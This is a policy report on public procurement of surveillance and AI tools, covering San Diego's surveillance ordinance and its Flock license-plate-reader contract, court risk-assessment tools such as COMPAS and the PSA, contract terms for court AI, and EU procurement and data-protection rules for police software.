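4. The council votes. To approve, it must find that the benefits outweigh the costs, that the use will safeguard civil rights, and that no effective alternative would cost less and affect rights less. It then adopts the use policy, which becomes legally enforceable.
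5. The city signs a contract and publishes it as far as the law permits. Any term that conflicts with the ordinance or the use policy is void.
6. By February 1 each year, staff report on data sharing, complaints, audits, violations, costs and changes to the software. The board gives its advice, and the council can continue, modify or rescind the policy.

The council must also approve donated technology and technology acquired without payment, so a free pilot does not escape review.

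Step 5 gives the city a strong position against a vendor's standard terms. If the use policy limits retention to 30 days, a contract that allows a year of retention conflicts with the policy and fails. But someone still has to notice the conflict and check the software. The San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *A Guide for Complying with the TRUST Ordinance* (2026) advises departments to test whether the vendor has applied the agreed settings or left the defaults in place.

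Residents can sue over a material violation and recover at least $1,000. However, the city first gets 30 days to fix the problem, which gives it a defense. A winning resident can recover at most $15,000 in lawyers' fees, and few lawyers would take a complicated surveillance case for that sum.

The ordinance also has many exemptions, including fixed cameras that protect city buildings, case-management systems, databases run by other agencies, and the work of city staff assigned to federal task forces. The city could keep using technology it had before September 9, 2022, without review until September 9, 2026.

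Another exemption covers software that police use to analyze data from approved or exempt technology. An AI tool that finds patterns in license plate records might therefore need no separate review. But the ordinance also requires new review of a contract that would expand a technology's capabilities, and it is unclear which rule would take precedence.

### The 2023 purchase

The board's first major case was a police proposal for 500 new streetlight cameras with built-in plate readers. In April 2023, a month after its members took office, the board received the documents, which named no vendor. In late May the San Diego Police Department's *Department Response to Privacy Advisory Board Questions* (2023) identified Ubicquia as the proposed supplier of the streetlights. It said Ubicquia might subcontract the plate readers to another company, which turned out to be Flock, and that the police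 would name the company "as the contracting process allows".

In its memo *San Diego Police Department Proposal to Acquire Smart Streetlights*, the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board urged the city council to reject the plan. The board had seen no contract, the use policy contained almost no meaningful information about data sharing, and the list of permitted uses was open-ended. Police had also told the board that Ubicquia would use the data to "train the computer vision model", a secondary use that a buyer can forbid. In addressing alternatives, the police had written only that no other vendor offered everything in one product. The board wanted them to consider separate products, such as ordinary cameras and stand-alone license plate readers.

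All six San Diego Privacy Advisory Board members present voted to reject the cameras, according to the board's *Minutes of Meeting* (2023). The city council approved them anyway, 7 to 2, KPBS reported.

The police had a partial excuse for the missing details, because the ordinance puts the review before the call for proposals, when a buyer normally should not know who the vendor will be. But San Diego's police already had a vendor in mind, so the board reviewed a plan shaped around one product without being able to examine that product properly. A second review, of the winning vendor's contract before the city signs it, would help. But once the council has adopted a use policy, the ordinance requires no further public review unless the contract expands what the technology can do.

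### What the annual reports revealed

The city paid $3,512,500 in December 2023 for installation and a year of service, and authorized another $1,449,602 for 2025, according to a San Diego Police Department report (2025). These sums cover both the cameras and the plate readers. The report gives no separate price for the readers because they were embedded in the streetlights.

The first annual report left out that other California police agencies had unauthorized access to San Diego's plate data from December 29, 2023 to January 17, 2024. Times of San Diego counts 12,914 searches of the database in that period. In a presentation, the San Diego Police Department (2025) blamed a Flock error at launch. The police told the board and the council about the access in June 2025, seventeen months after it ended. Police chief Scott Wahl called it "an honest miss" that the police and Flock had quickly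 corrected, according to KPBS (2025).

The San Diego Police Department's *Revised Annual Report Automated License Plate Recognition (ALPR)* (2025) added the incident. It also records that police had stopped sharing plate data with federal and out-of-state agencies after guidance from the state's justice department. In 2024, police had shared the data ten times with two federal agencies that handle immigration and customs, but maintained that none of the cases concerned immigration. California law bars such sharing whatever the reason.

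These facts became public because of the duty to report, but only after the police had found the error themselves. Even a later version of the report, from October 2025, lists no configuration changes that expanded or reduced the system's capabilities, although closing the database to outsiders presumably required one. An independent auditor with access to Flock's record of settings could have found the problem much sooner.

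The review process improved some terms. The San Diego Police Department credits work with the board for added safeguards in the plate-reader policy (*Annual Surveillance Report 2025*, 2026). The council renewed its approval in December 2025.

### The November 2026 vote

Support weakened during 2026 as residents worried about immigration enforcement and police misuse. McWhinney (2026), in *Council Takes First Step Toward Canceling Flock Contract*, reported that a council committee voted unanimously on October 21 to advance a proposal to cancel the contract. News then emerged that police had used the plate readers in an internal investigation to track an officer and a domestic violence victim with whom he allegedly had an inappropriate relationship.

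According to NBC 7 San Diego's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026), the police had used the license plate readers in six internal investigations of specific allegations and said their policy allowed this. If the police were right, the policy allowed more than some councilmembers had understood when they approved it. In 2023, the board had warned about open-ended uses. Limiting searches to recorded crimes and missing people would have ruled out purely disciplinary searches.

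Three council members who had supported the plate readers in 2025 changed sides, giving opponents enough votes to override a veto, and the mayor announced that he would not veto the decision. On November 16 the council voted 7 to 0, with two members absent, to withdraw permission for the readers. It voted separately, 5 to 2, to withdraw permission for the streetlight cameras, and kept dozens of other police technologies. The ordinance allowed separate votes because the readers and cameras each had their own use policy, even though the city had bought them as one device.

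By noon the next day, only two administrators still had access, which they needed to help shut the system down. Police kept records they had already saved as evidence, and the rest were to be deleted. Flock confirmed on November 20 that it had disconnected its services. Because the council acted through its annual review, it did not have to show that Flock had broken the contract.

San Diego's ordinance gave opponents official figures and a guaranteed yearly vote, but it did not stop the purchase. It is unclear how much credit the ordinance deserves, because San Diego had already switched off one set of streetlight cameras in 2020 without such a law, and other cities ended Flock contracts in 2026 after discoveries like Mountain View's. Many elected officials in San Francisco, which also has a surveillance ordinance, still defend the city's Flock cameras, according to KQED's *As Bay Area Cities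 Break Up With Flock, Pushback to Surveillance Mounts*.

### The police case for speed, secrecy and results

San Diego's police credit the readers with helping in more than 600 investigations, over 420 arrests and the recovery of 440 stolen vehicles. The mayor says in *City Council to Hold Annual Review*, on the city's news site Inside San Diego, that the readers aided a third of homicide investigations in 2024 and that police could not have solved four of those cases without them. These four cases are the best evidence for the program, because the other figures do not show what would have happened without the cameras. However, the city itself made the judgment that the four cases were otherwise unsolvable.

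The mayor also points to a 20% fall in vehicle theft between 2023 and 2024. This is weak evidence that the cameras reduced theft, since the FBI estimates that vehicle theft fell by almost 19% across the country in 2024.

The payments through 2025 come to about $8,300 for each investigation the readers assisted. They total less than the $5.8 million in stolen property that police say they recovered, though police would probably have found some of it without the readers.

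Inside San Diego's *From the Mayor's Desk* said that each technology took about six months and nine community meetings to review, and complained that the review covered the 911 dispatch system and even Google Maps. The complaint had merit, because staff had identified more than 300 existing technologies to review, which would take more than 25 years at the ordinance's minimum pace of one a month. The 2024 amendments exempted many routine tools, but Pegah Parsi, the board's vice chair, told Courthouse News that they had "stripped significant amount of oversight from the community".

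The argument for a faster review is weaker for the plate readers, because the board finished its review about two months after it received the proposal. The meetings are also less of a burden than nine separate events would be, because police typically hold one and broadcast it to staffed locations elsewhere, as a lieutenant explained in Axios' *How San Diego gets surveillance tech approved* (2026).

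Police also argue for secrecy, and the ordinance allows some. Staff may leave out information that would undermine the city's legitimate security interests and may brief the council on cybersecurity in private. San Diego's police published the locations of all 500 cameras and still reported hundreds of arrests, though other technologies may need more secrecy.

### New York's disclosure law

New York City's Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act of 2020 requires the police to disclose their surveillance technology but does not require the city council to approve it. The police must publish a draft policy at least 90 days before they use a new surveillance technology. The policy covers what the technology can do, the rules for its use, how long the police keep data, who else can get it, and whether the technology may affect some groups more than others. The public has 45 days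 to comment. The police then consider the comments and publish a final policy. An inspector general audits compliance every year.

| | San Diego | New York City |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the process | Plans to seek proposals, accept a gift or acquire the technology | Plans to use the technology |
| Who reviews the documents | Residents, an advisory board and the council | Residents, who may comment |
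| Who decides | The council | The police |
| What happens later | Annual report and council review | Annual audit |

New York's POST Act is quicker and lets police keep control of operational decisions. But because it applies before use, not before purchase, the police may already have signed a contract when residents first read the policy. Accepting a comment that asks for shorter data retention could then require the police to renegotiate with the vendor. The city council could still cut the budget or pass a new law, but the act does not give it a vote on each technology.

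### Four other California councils

Four California councils faced similar decisions in late 2026. They seem to have used ordinary powers over contracts and city boards, so these cases show what a public vote can do even without a process like San Diego's.

| City | Decision | Effect on the vendor | Effect on privacy terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albany, September 8 | Rejected a Motorola contract | Flock's contract ended without a replacement | None; the city chose not to buy |
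| Los Angeles, October 6 | Delayed a free Axon pilot | None | Council review of a revised police policy |
| Sacramento, November 17 | Approved an Axon contract with conditions | None | Stricter terms, if Axon agrees |
| Fresno, December 3 | Approved an Axon contract | Axon replaces Flock | None yet; rules on use are to follow |

Albany had done much of what a careful buyer should do. It sought a vendor with public dashboards and a record of transparency, and received six proposals. The Motorola contract would have reduced the number of cameras from 34 to 24. According to *Flock is out* (Aleksey, 2026), the police chief said the contract contained his department's "own high standards and values". Four members still voted against it, and the fifth abstained. John Miki, one of the four, said residents distrusted the companies and feared that others would misuse the data. Better contract terms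 can't fully resolve that objection, because residents would still have to trust someone to enforce them.

Axon offered Los Angeles a free three-month pilot of plate readers on streetlights, with Ubicquia installing them. The city council voted 10 to 4 to take over the police commission's decision and send the pilot to a committee, with a final vote targeted for October 23. MyNewsLA's *LA City Council to Consider Review of Police Camera Contracts* (2026) reports that the police had already revised their data policy to give the city full ownership, ban unauthorized secondary use and limit which officers had access. The delay let councilmembers examine these rules before the cameras went up, but did not itself change them. The vote mainly concerned the pilot, not a ten-year, $235 million Axon contract that the commission had also approved.

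Sacramento's city council did the most to change the terms. It approved a $17.7 million body camera contract with Axon on condition that the city own all the data, Axon not use it to train AI, and no outside agency get access by default without a verified investigation. *Sacramento's $17.7M Axon contract buys body cameras* (Wu, 2026) reported that the contract returns to the council if Axon refuses. The council also wanted data to be deleted automatically but had not decided after how many days. The number matters because Sacramento's police currently keep surveillance data for between 90 days and two years.

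So far, Fresno has changed only its vendor. Its council unanimously approved a $26.6 million, five-year agreement with Axon that includes 88 plate readers (Morano, 2026, *Axon cameras in Fresno replace Flock, despite outcry from residents*). The council must vote on an ordinance governing the cameras' use before they turn on, but the city agreed to the purchase before deciding what it needs from the vendor. If the rules call for a feature that Axon does not offer, Fresno will have to negotiate for it with much less bargaining power. The Flock contract is due to expire in February, so councilmembers will also be under pressure to finish the rules quickly.

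### Bundled purchases

Fresno and Sacramento both bought bundles, in which one contract covers several products. Fresno's includes an AI system that handles non-emergency phone calls. Sacramento's combines body cameras and stun guns with Fusus, Axon's software for showing camera feeds and other surveillance data on one map. Bundles can offer discounts and systems that work together. But a councilmember who wants body cameras and objects to the map software can only vote on the whole contract, and the total price doesn't show how much dropping the software would save.

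San Diego's separate use policies solve part of this problem because the council can approve one product in a bundle and reject another. The contract also has to allow that choice. A buyer can ask every vendor for a separate price for each product and reserve the right to cancel one product without losing the discount on the others.

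## Risk-assessment and other AI tools bought by courts

San Diego's ordinance governs what the city buys. The criminal court there is part of California's judicial branch, which has its own purchasing rules, so the city council has no vote on the court's software.

The buyer is often a statewide body. In February 2020 the Judicial Council of California, which makes policy for the state's courts, sought software for assessing defendants before trial. Under the council's *Pretrial Risk Assessment Application for the Superior Courts of California* (2020), it signs a master agreement with each winning vendor. Any of the 58 trial courts can then order the software by signing its own agreement. County probation departments may also use the software, but they sign neither agreement, so the vendor's contract is of little help if a probation officer misuses a defendant's record. The court needs a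 separate arrangement with the department.

Courts also hold records that are closed to the public, such as juvenile cases, medical reports and sealed files. A judge can seal a file years after a vendor has copied it. *A Human Rights Approach to Justice Technology Procurement* describes an apparent case in which a major vendor of court software left non-public databases open, and another company scraped and published the data.

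Buying AI for a court differs from buying it for police mainly because a judge must give a fair hearing. Police can follow a software lead without telling the suspect, but a defendant is generally entitled to respond to the information a judge relies on. A court therefore has to show the defendant the risk score, and ideally how it was calculated, while keeping the score from most other people. Few vendors write their standard confidentiality clauses with both needs in mind.

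### Two kinds of risk score

COMPAS and the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) both estimate what a defendant will do by comparing that person with groups of past defendants, but they need very different amounts of data.

| | COMPAS, as Wisconsin used it | Public Safety Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Information used | The criminal file and an interview | Nine factors from age, current charge and criminal history |
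| Results | Three risk scores from 1 to 10, and a separate assessment of needs such as housing | Two risk scores from 1 to 6, and a flag for violence |
| Main purpose | Placing, supervising and treating offenders | Deciding on release before trial |
| How factors count | Trade secret | Published |

The COMPAS interview creates sensitive records that the court did not have before. ProPublica counted 137 questions. They can cover drug use and criminal associates, so the interview also collects information about people who are not charged with anything. Collecting this information may be justified for planning treatment, but a court that only wants to know whether someone will return for trial probably does not need it.

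The PSA needs no interview. Its two scores estimate the risk of missing court and the risk of a new arrest. A lawyer can work through the short point tables in Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) by hand. For example, a current violent charge adds two points toward the violence flag, another pending charge adds one, and a prior conviction adds one. Four points trigger the flag. If the lawyer proves that a court had already dismissed the pending charge, the total falls to three and the flag is removed.

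Having fewer inputs does not make the PSA neutral. It does not use race as an input, but it counts past convictions, which partly reflect whom the police chose to arrest. Stanislaus County (2022), in California, therefore goes too far in describing the tool as free of bias from ethnicity, culture or socioeconomic level.

### State v. Loomis

The best-known challenge to a secret score is *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included three COMPAS scores, all high. The judge mentioned the scores when ruling out probation and imposed six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

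Northpointe, which made COMPAS, would not disclose how it weighed the factors or calculated the scores. Loomis argued that he could not check the accuracy of information used to sentence him, that the scores described groups rather than him as an individual, and that COMPAS improperly took his sex into account. Defense expert David Thompson testified that the judge did not know which state's population Loomis was being compared with.

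The court ruled against Loomis 7 to 0, with two concurring opinions, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016). The court pointed out that he had seen the same report as the judge, including 21 questions and answers about his record. He could correct a wrong answer or argue that other evidence made the scores unreliable.

This was of limited use to Loomis. The report listed twelve earlier arrests. If the true number had been eleven, he could have corrected it. But unlike a defendant with a PSA score, he could not have shown whether the correction would lower his score.

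The court did limit how judges use COMPAS. They may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and the scores may not be the deciding factor in whether a person can live safely in the community under supervision. Every sentencing report with COMPAS scores must also carry four warnings:

- The vendor has refused to disclose how it weighs factors and calculates scores.
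- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- Users must keep checking and adjusting it as populations change.

A judge who reads these warnings learns that the score may be wrong, but not how often or in which direction. The evidence the court reviewed was mixed. A 2007 study for California's prison system found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending there. A 2010 study found that the general COMPAS score met the usual standard for accuracy but the violence score did not. ProPublica found that in Broward County, Florida, black defendants were far more likely than white defendants to be wrongly rated as higher risk by COMPAS, which Northpointe disputed. The judges wrote that they were in no position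 to evaluate the science.

### What Wisconsin could have required

A buyer can make a vendor supply evidence before the buyer pays, but Wisconsin's courts did not choose the risk-assessment tool COMPAS. The state's Department of Corrections selected it in 2012 for its own officers to use statewide, and the scores then reached judges through sentencing reports. The reports warned that "risk scores are not intended to determine the severity of the sentence".

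The department could have made the purchase conditional on a validation study of Wisconsin offenders that reported error rates by race and sex. New York published a study of COMPAS on its own probationers in September 2012, so this was feasible. Four years later, Wisconsin had still not completed one.

The department could also have required Northpointe to recalculate a score whenever a defendant corrected an answer. That would have shown Loomis the effect of a mistake without revealing the formula. If the department did not want judges to use the risk scores in sentencing, it could have asked for a version of the report that left them out but kept the section on needs, which Loomis did not object to.

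Wisconsin agencies are still looking to buy risk-assessment tools. In June 2026, Milwaukee County asked vendors in its *Request for Information Pretrial Software* (2026) about costs and requirements for pretrial management and "evidence-based risk assessment". At this early stage, a buyer can also ask what each vendor will disclose to defendants.

### Should the formula stay secret?

Vendors have a reasonable commercial argument for keeping their scoring formulas secret. A formula is expensive to develop, and a competitor that knew the questions and weights could sell the same tool without paying for the research. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) has a public formula, but it does not disprove this argument, because a charitable foundation paid for its development and did not need to recover the cost through sales.

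A vendor can also argue that defendants would game a published formula. This is somewhat plausible for interview answers, such as whether a person's friends commit crimes, but it hardly applies to past convictions, which a defendant cannot change. COMPAS's risk scores are based largely on criminal history.

The defendant's need is stronger, because a wrong score can contribute to years in prison and the defendant did not choose the vendor. But courts can meet that need without exposing everything. In *United States v. Ellis*, a federal court ordered Cybergenetics, a maker of DNA-analysis software, to disclose its code to the defense. A judge can limit such disclosure to the defense's lawyers and experts. For a risk score, the factors, their weights and the calculation of the defendant's own score matter more than the code.

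Defendants should not have to rely on winning that order. Loomis argued that COMPAS would fail the test for scientific evidence at trial, but the Wisconsin Supreme Court did not decide the point because the rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing. A right to see the calculation is much more secure if the contract grants it.

### Idaho's ban on trade-secret claims

In 2019 Idaho became the first state to pass a law specifically on the transparency of pretrial risk tools, according to *Idaho Enacts Law Requiring Transparency in Pre-Trial Risk Assessments* (2019) by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group. MuckRock's *Idaho legislators approve law requiring transparency for risk assessment tools* reported that the bill passed the state's House unanimously. The law took effect that July.

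Under *Idaho Code § 19-1910*, the public may inspect, audit and test the material used to build and validate a risk-assessment tool. If a court considers a defendant's score, the parties may review all the data and calculations behind it. Neither the tool's builder nor its user may claim trade-secret protection. The law's sponsor told KTVB, a Boise television station, that governments in other states had used trade secrecy to refuse public-records requests.

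For a buyer, this rule is easier to apply than a negotiated clause. Every vendor faces it, so none can undercut the others with a secret product. But the law covers only pretrial tools, so it would not have helped Loomis, whose scores affected his sentence.

The first rule also creates a privacy problem, because risk tools are built using other defendants' records. A court buying a tool under such a law should require the vendor to prepare a version of the data for inspection that does not identify those defendants.

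No published study seems to examine whether the law changed which tools Idaho's courts use or how often defendants contest their scores. Disclosure also doesn't make a tool fair. The ACLU of Idaho's *HB 118 AA Pretrial Risk Assessment Algorithm* (2019) supported the bill but called for strengthening it, because counties were adopting tools that it considered racially biased.

The California Legislature's *SB36* (2019) requires pretrial agencies to publish their tools' factors, weights and validation studies, and to choose only tools that allow this. It also requires the Judicial Council to publish a yearly report on outcomes and possible bias in pretrial release. California's law should produce better evidence than Idaho's on how the tools perform, but Idaho's gives defendants a clearer right to see the calculation in their own case.

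### California's call for proposals

The state budget that funded the program behind the Judicial Council's 2020 call had set a goal of expanding the use of tools whose "factors, weights, and studies" are public. The council was buying software to run such tools and connect them to the records of courts, jails and probation departments.

The contract terms attached to the call, the Judicial Council of California's *JCC Standard Terms and Conditions* (2020), place strong limits on the vendor. Each court owns its data. The vendor may use the data only to provide the service, and the terms prohibit unauthorized use "including data mining, or any commercial use". The vendor must store the data in the continental United States and report a data breach within two hours. If someone subpoenas the data, the vendor must tell the court before responding. A court can also end the contract on 30 days'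 notice without proving that the vendor violated it, and the vendor cannot transfer the contract without the council's consent. Berkeley's oversight board had to ask for both protections in the Flock contract.

The terms are also weaker on deletion because they set no deadline for it. The vendor must erase every copy, including backups, if a court asks, but otherwise records may stay on its servers indefinitely. A court could fix this by setting a deadline for each type of record, such as 90 days after a case ends.

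Second, the software license lets courts give "any law enforcement, immigration, judicial or other governmental entity" access to the software for purposes reasonably related to the work of California's courts. It does not require any court to share its data, but a court that wants to keep immigration agents out of its pretrial records has to do so through its own policy and settings. A better clause would list the agencies that may have access and the records each may see.

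Third, each court must treat the vendor's software as confidential, and the confidentiality section has no exception for a defendant who wants to contest a score. This duty would not cover the PSA's weights, which are already public, but it might cover a proprietary tool's weights, and that would conflict with the program's goal. Adding one sentence to the contract could solve this: "The court may disclose to any party the factors, weights and calculations used to produce that party's score."

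### How California scored the proposals

The scoring gave vendors little reason to compete on privacy.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Cost | 40 |
| Response to the functional and technical requirements | 27 |
| Approach and methods | 20 |
| Acceptance of the contract terms | 7 |
| Experience and finances | 3 |
| Use of businesses owned by disabled veterans | 3 |

The 27 points for requirements included security, and privacy had no separate criterion. Vendors could also ask to change the contract terms. A vendor that objected to the ban on commercial use would have lost at most seven points, unless the council rejected its proposal, and it could have made up the loss with a lower price. The council should have made the clauses on data ownership, secondary use and deletion mandatory, and invited objections only to the rest.

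The Judicial Council of California's *Completed Non-Cost Evaluation Results* (2020) lists scores out of 60 for four vendors. Equivant, formerly Northpointe, the maker of COMPAS, received 43 points, FivePoint Solutions and Journal Technologies received 42 each, and Tyler Technologies received 31. The council published only these totals, so outsiders cannot tell whether the handling of personal data affected any vendor's score.

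The first three vendors won places, according to the Judicial Council of California's *Notice of Intent to Award* (2020). The council's five-year agreement with Journal Technologies began in November 2020 and can be extended to October 2030, so courts may still be ordering under terms drafted before generative AI became common.

### Michigan pays for a tool of its own

Michigan avoided the trade-secret problem by commissioning a tool that the courts would own. Since October 2024, state law has required a screening before a court detains a young person awaiting a hearing. The court must share the results with all parties before the detention hearing.

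The Michigan State Court Administrative Office's *Development and Implementation of a Statewide Juvenile Detention Screening Instrument (JDSI)* (2025) invited proposals for one tool to serve all 83 counties, for no more than $300,000. The office will own all written and visual work, so it can publish the questions and scoring without asking the vendor. The public pays for the research up front, which also answers the vendors' argument about recovering their costs.

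The call is much less thorough about the data needed to build the tool, which may include young people's records. It leaves security, storage and destruction to a data-sharing agreement that the winner will sign before receiving any confidential information. That protects the records in the meantime. But bidders had to set their prices without knowing the rules, and evaluators could not compare how well each bidder would meet them. The office could have attached a draft agreement to the call.

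Two of its clauses also conflict. One requires the vendor to keep "working documents of any kind" for seven years after the project. Another requires it to return all confidential information as soon as the contract ends and permanently delete its electronic copies. A spreadsheet of detained teenagers could fall under both. An exception to the seven-year rule for anything that identifies a young person would remove the conflict.

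The call requires the tool to predict risk accurately but does not require vendors to include a plan to validate it. It says the "best proposals" would include one, possibly as a second phase at extra cost. The call also cites a state task force's finding that black youth are overrepresented throughout Michigan's juvenile justice system, but it does not ask bidders to test whether the tool's error rates differ by race.

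Courts can test tools later, but this is slower. In March 2024 the Administrative Office of the Illinois Courts' *Adult and Juvenile Risk Assessment Validation* (2024) sought a vendor to validate two tools the state already had and to propose changes. By then, any errors in the tools may have affected real cases. Michigan could have reserved part of its budget to test its tool on past cases, and withheld the final payment until the tool passed.

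### What the public can learn from a court

*Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* (2018), by Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman, tested how much governments disclose about such tools. Brauneis and Goodman sent 42 public-records requests to agencies in 23 states about six predictive programs, including the PSA. Only Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, supplied both its algorithm and substantial detail about how it was developed, and that tool was for child welfare rather than criminal justice.

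The study found three main obstacles to disclosure. Agencies had not created adequate records about their algorithms, they had not insisted on a right to disclose in their agreements, and vendors claimed secrecy. A buyer can deal with all three in the contract. The study is old, and the PSA's weights are now easy to find, but its first finding still matters because nobody can use a records law to get a validation study that was never written.

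Another obstacle is that many disclosure laws exclude courts. The US Freedom of Information Act covers federal agencies but not federal courts, and state laws vary. Britain's Freedom of Information Act exempts information that a public body holds only because it is in court records. In the European Union, data protection authorities cannot supervise courts acting in their judicial capacity, and Britain has a similar rule. These exclusions protect judges from pressure by other parts of government, but they also mean fewer outsiders can examine the tools judges use.

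Public access therefore depends largely on whether a document concerns running the court or deciding a case. A software contract is administrative. In California, rule 10.500 of the Rules of Court gives the public access to the judicial branch's administrative records, and the Judicial Council's call for proposals warned vendors that their submissions would become public records. Vendors could mark passages as confidential, but the council would decide whether the rule exempted them. Michigan's call required more of vendors, who had to submit proprietary material in a separate sealed envelope with a lawyer's letter explaining why each document was not a public record.

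Such rules apply to records the court holds. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem* points out that public-records laws do not directly cover private vendors. If only the vendor has the test results or the history of changes to the formula, a request to the court may produce nothing. The contract should require the vendor to give the court these documents, preferably in a version the court may publish.

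### Transcription, translation and drafting tools

The newer AI tools that courts buy handle more text than risk-assessment tools do, and much of it is more sensitive. A transcription tool may record a closed hearing or a whispered conversation between a lawyer and client. A summarizing tool needs the whole case file, and a drafting tool may reveal how a judge is leaning before the ruling.

Court administrations have focused on what staff may type into these tools. California's rule 10.430, in force since September 2025, requires courts that allow generative AI to adopt a policy banning staff from entering confidential or other nonpublic information into public AI systems. New York's court system adopted an interim policy in October 2025 that limits staff to approved products and bars them from entering confidential material into systems that do not run on a private model. Guidance for judges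 in England and Wales tells them to treat anything they enter into a public chatbot as published to the world.

These policies address the most obvious danger, a clerk pasting a sealed report into a free chatbot, but they do less about tools the court has bought. A private system can still keep recordings for months, and its vendor may want to train on them, so the contract has to cover retention and training.

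California's 2020 terms, a useful starting point, ban using court data for anything except the service, which would probably rule out training a general model. But the terms define the service to include the software and its upgrades, so a vendor could argue that the service includes training the next version. An explicit ban on training, testing or fine-tuning any model with court data would prevent that argument. This ban matters most for sealed files, because deleting a file later would not undo the training.

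The same terms require a court's written consent before the vendor uses a subcontractor, which must accept the vendor's conditions. Many transcription and summarizing products send text to another company's language model, so the court should ask for the name of every company that receives it. The terms also let a court refuse an update that adds "undesired functionality". This would keep out unwanted AI features only where the court installs updates itself, so contracts for software on the vendor's servers need a separate clause requiring the court's approval for new features.

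When a judge seals or expunges a record, the court must be able to delete that case's recording, transcript and any summary from the vendor's systems without ending the contract. Evaluators can test this by loading an invented case, ordering its deletion and searching for a distinctive phrase from it. They should also ask the vendor to prove that the phrase is gone from its backups and from the systems of any company that processed the text.

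Access logs need more care in a court system than in a police system, because a log of every question a judge asked a drafting tool would expose the judge's thinking. A log of who opened a sealed file, however, protects the people in it. A court could have the vendor record only the user, time and case number, which would show who used the tool on a case. The court could store the text of prompts only on its own servers, or not keep it at all.

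## European Union rules and model contract clauses

The courts in California and Michigan had to write most of their data protections into contracts, but in the European Union much of the protection is already law. A police force drafting a call for proposals there has to turn general legal duties into specific terms that a vendor must meet and an evaluator can check.

As a hypothetical example, a regional police force in an EU country wants case-analysis software. The vendor-hosted software would search case files, license-plate records and data from seized phones. One module would link burglaries that look like the work of the same offender. A second, optional module would name possible suspects.

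Four EU laws affect a police force's purchase of an AI system. The public procurement directive (2014/24/EU) governs how the force chooses a vendor for any contract above a set value. The Law Enforcement Directive (2016/680) governs police use of personal data, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs most other uses. The AI Act adds duties for systems it classifies as high-risk. The GDPR and the AI Act apply directly, while the two directives bind the force through national laws, so their details vary between countries.

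### Requirements that evaluators can check

Technical specifications are the characteristics a product must have, so they are the natural place for mandatory privacy limits. The procurement directive lets a buyer describe a result, such as "the system deletes unlinked phone data after 90 days", or cite a technical standard, as long as the buyer accepts equivalents. A buyer may not normally name a brand or describe features so narrowly that they favor one. Even without naming Palantir, a police force could break this rule by copying its specification from a demonstration of Palantir's software.

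Award criteria must be linked to the subject of the contract, but they can concern any stage of the product's life, including how the vendor makes and delivers it. The force can therefore give points for how the vendor trained the suspect module, or for limits on what its engineers see during repairs. It cannot give points for the vendor's general privacy policy, which is not specific to this software.

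Under Article 67(4), the call must include specifications that let evaluators verify what vendors tell them, including their privacy claims. In case of doubt, the buyer "shall verify effectively the accuracy" of the vendor's information and proof.

The rule originated in *EVN and Wienstrom* (2003), a case about an electricity contract. Austrian authorities had allocated 45% of the points to the amount of renewable energy bidders could supply, but could not check the bidders' figures. The European Court of Justice held that a buyer violates equal treatment if it neither intends nor is able to verify such information, since an honest bidder may lose to one that exaggerates.

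A vendor's promise to erase phone data from its backups is as hard to verify from outside as the source of electricity. If the force wants to award points for this promise, the call for tenders should state what proof it will accept, such as an auditor's report or a deletion test. The directive requires evaluators to test only the statements they have reason to doubt, which is little help to a force that lacks the skill to recognize a doubtful statement. The main parties who can challenge a breach of the rules are companies that wanted the contract, and they may not care about the privacy of burglary victims.

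The directive also allows several degrees of secrecy. The force must generally protect trade secrets that vendors mark as confidential. It may leave details out of the award notice if publishing them would impede law enforcement. It can exempt the whole contract from the directive to protect the country's essential security interests, but only if milder measures, such as confidentiality duties for bidders, would not be enough. (A separate directive from 2009 covers many security purchases that involve classified information.) Software for linking burglaries would be very unlikely to qualify for a full exemption. Even if the system also held informants' identities, the force could usually protect them by keeping real records away from bidders.

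### What the Law Enforcement Directive adds

The Law Enforcement Directive applies when police, prosecutors or criminal courts use personal data to prevent, investigate or prosecute crimes, or to carry out sentences. The GDPR covers a police force's personnel files, its records about bidders, and civil courts' use of personal data. The GDPR would also apply if a vendor used case files for its own purposes, such as training its next product, and the force would need a legal basis for giving the vendor the data.

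The force also needs a national law that permits the analysis itself. In February 2023 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down Hamburg's rules on automated police data analysis and ordered Hesse, whose police already used Palantir software, to rewrite its own. Both states' rules set too few limits on which data the police could combine and for which crimes. A force should confirm that it has the legal power to run the analysis before it buys a system, because a contract clause cannot grant that power.

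The directive requires data protection by design from the time the controller decides on the means of processing. For bought software, that is roughly when the force writes its specification and picks a product. By default, the system may process only the data needed for each purpose, which limits how much it collects, how long it keeps the data and who can see them. A product like Flock's, with sharing that was "permissive out of the box", would be hard to defend under this rule. The directive also requires police to distinguish suspects, convicted people, victims and witnesses as far as possible. The specification should therefore require a field for each person's role in a case, and search filters that use it.

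Under the Law Enforcement Directive, a police force's contract with a processor must require the vendor to act only on the force's instructions, keep the data confidential, get written authorization before hiring a subcontractor to handle the data, and return or delete all the data when the service ends. The vendor must also give the force the information needed to show that it complies. The GDPR has a similar list but also requires processors to allow audits and inspections, which the directive does not mention. A force that copies only the directive's mandatory terms may therefore have a weaker right to inspect its vendor than a public body covered by the GDPR has.

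Police law has stricter logging rules. Automated systems must log when someone collects, alters, consults, discloses, combines or erases data. Logs of consultation and disclosure must make it possible to establish the reason, the date and time and, as far as possible, who consulted or disclosed the data and who received it. Countries could give some older police databases extra time to comply, until May 2026 at the latest. The logging rules affect case-analysis software because one search may query several databases. If each database records only that "the analysis platform" made the query, the logs won't show which officer ran the search. The call for tenders should require the software to pass the officer's identity and reason to every database it searches.

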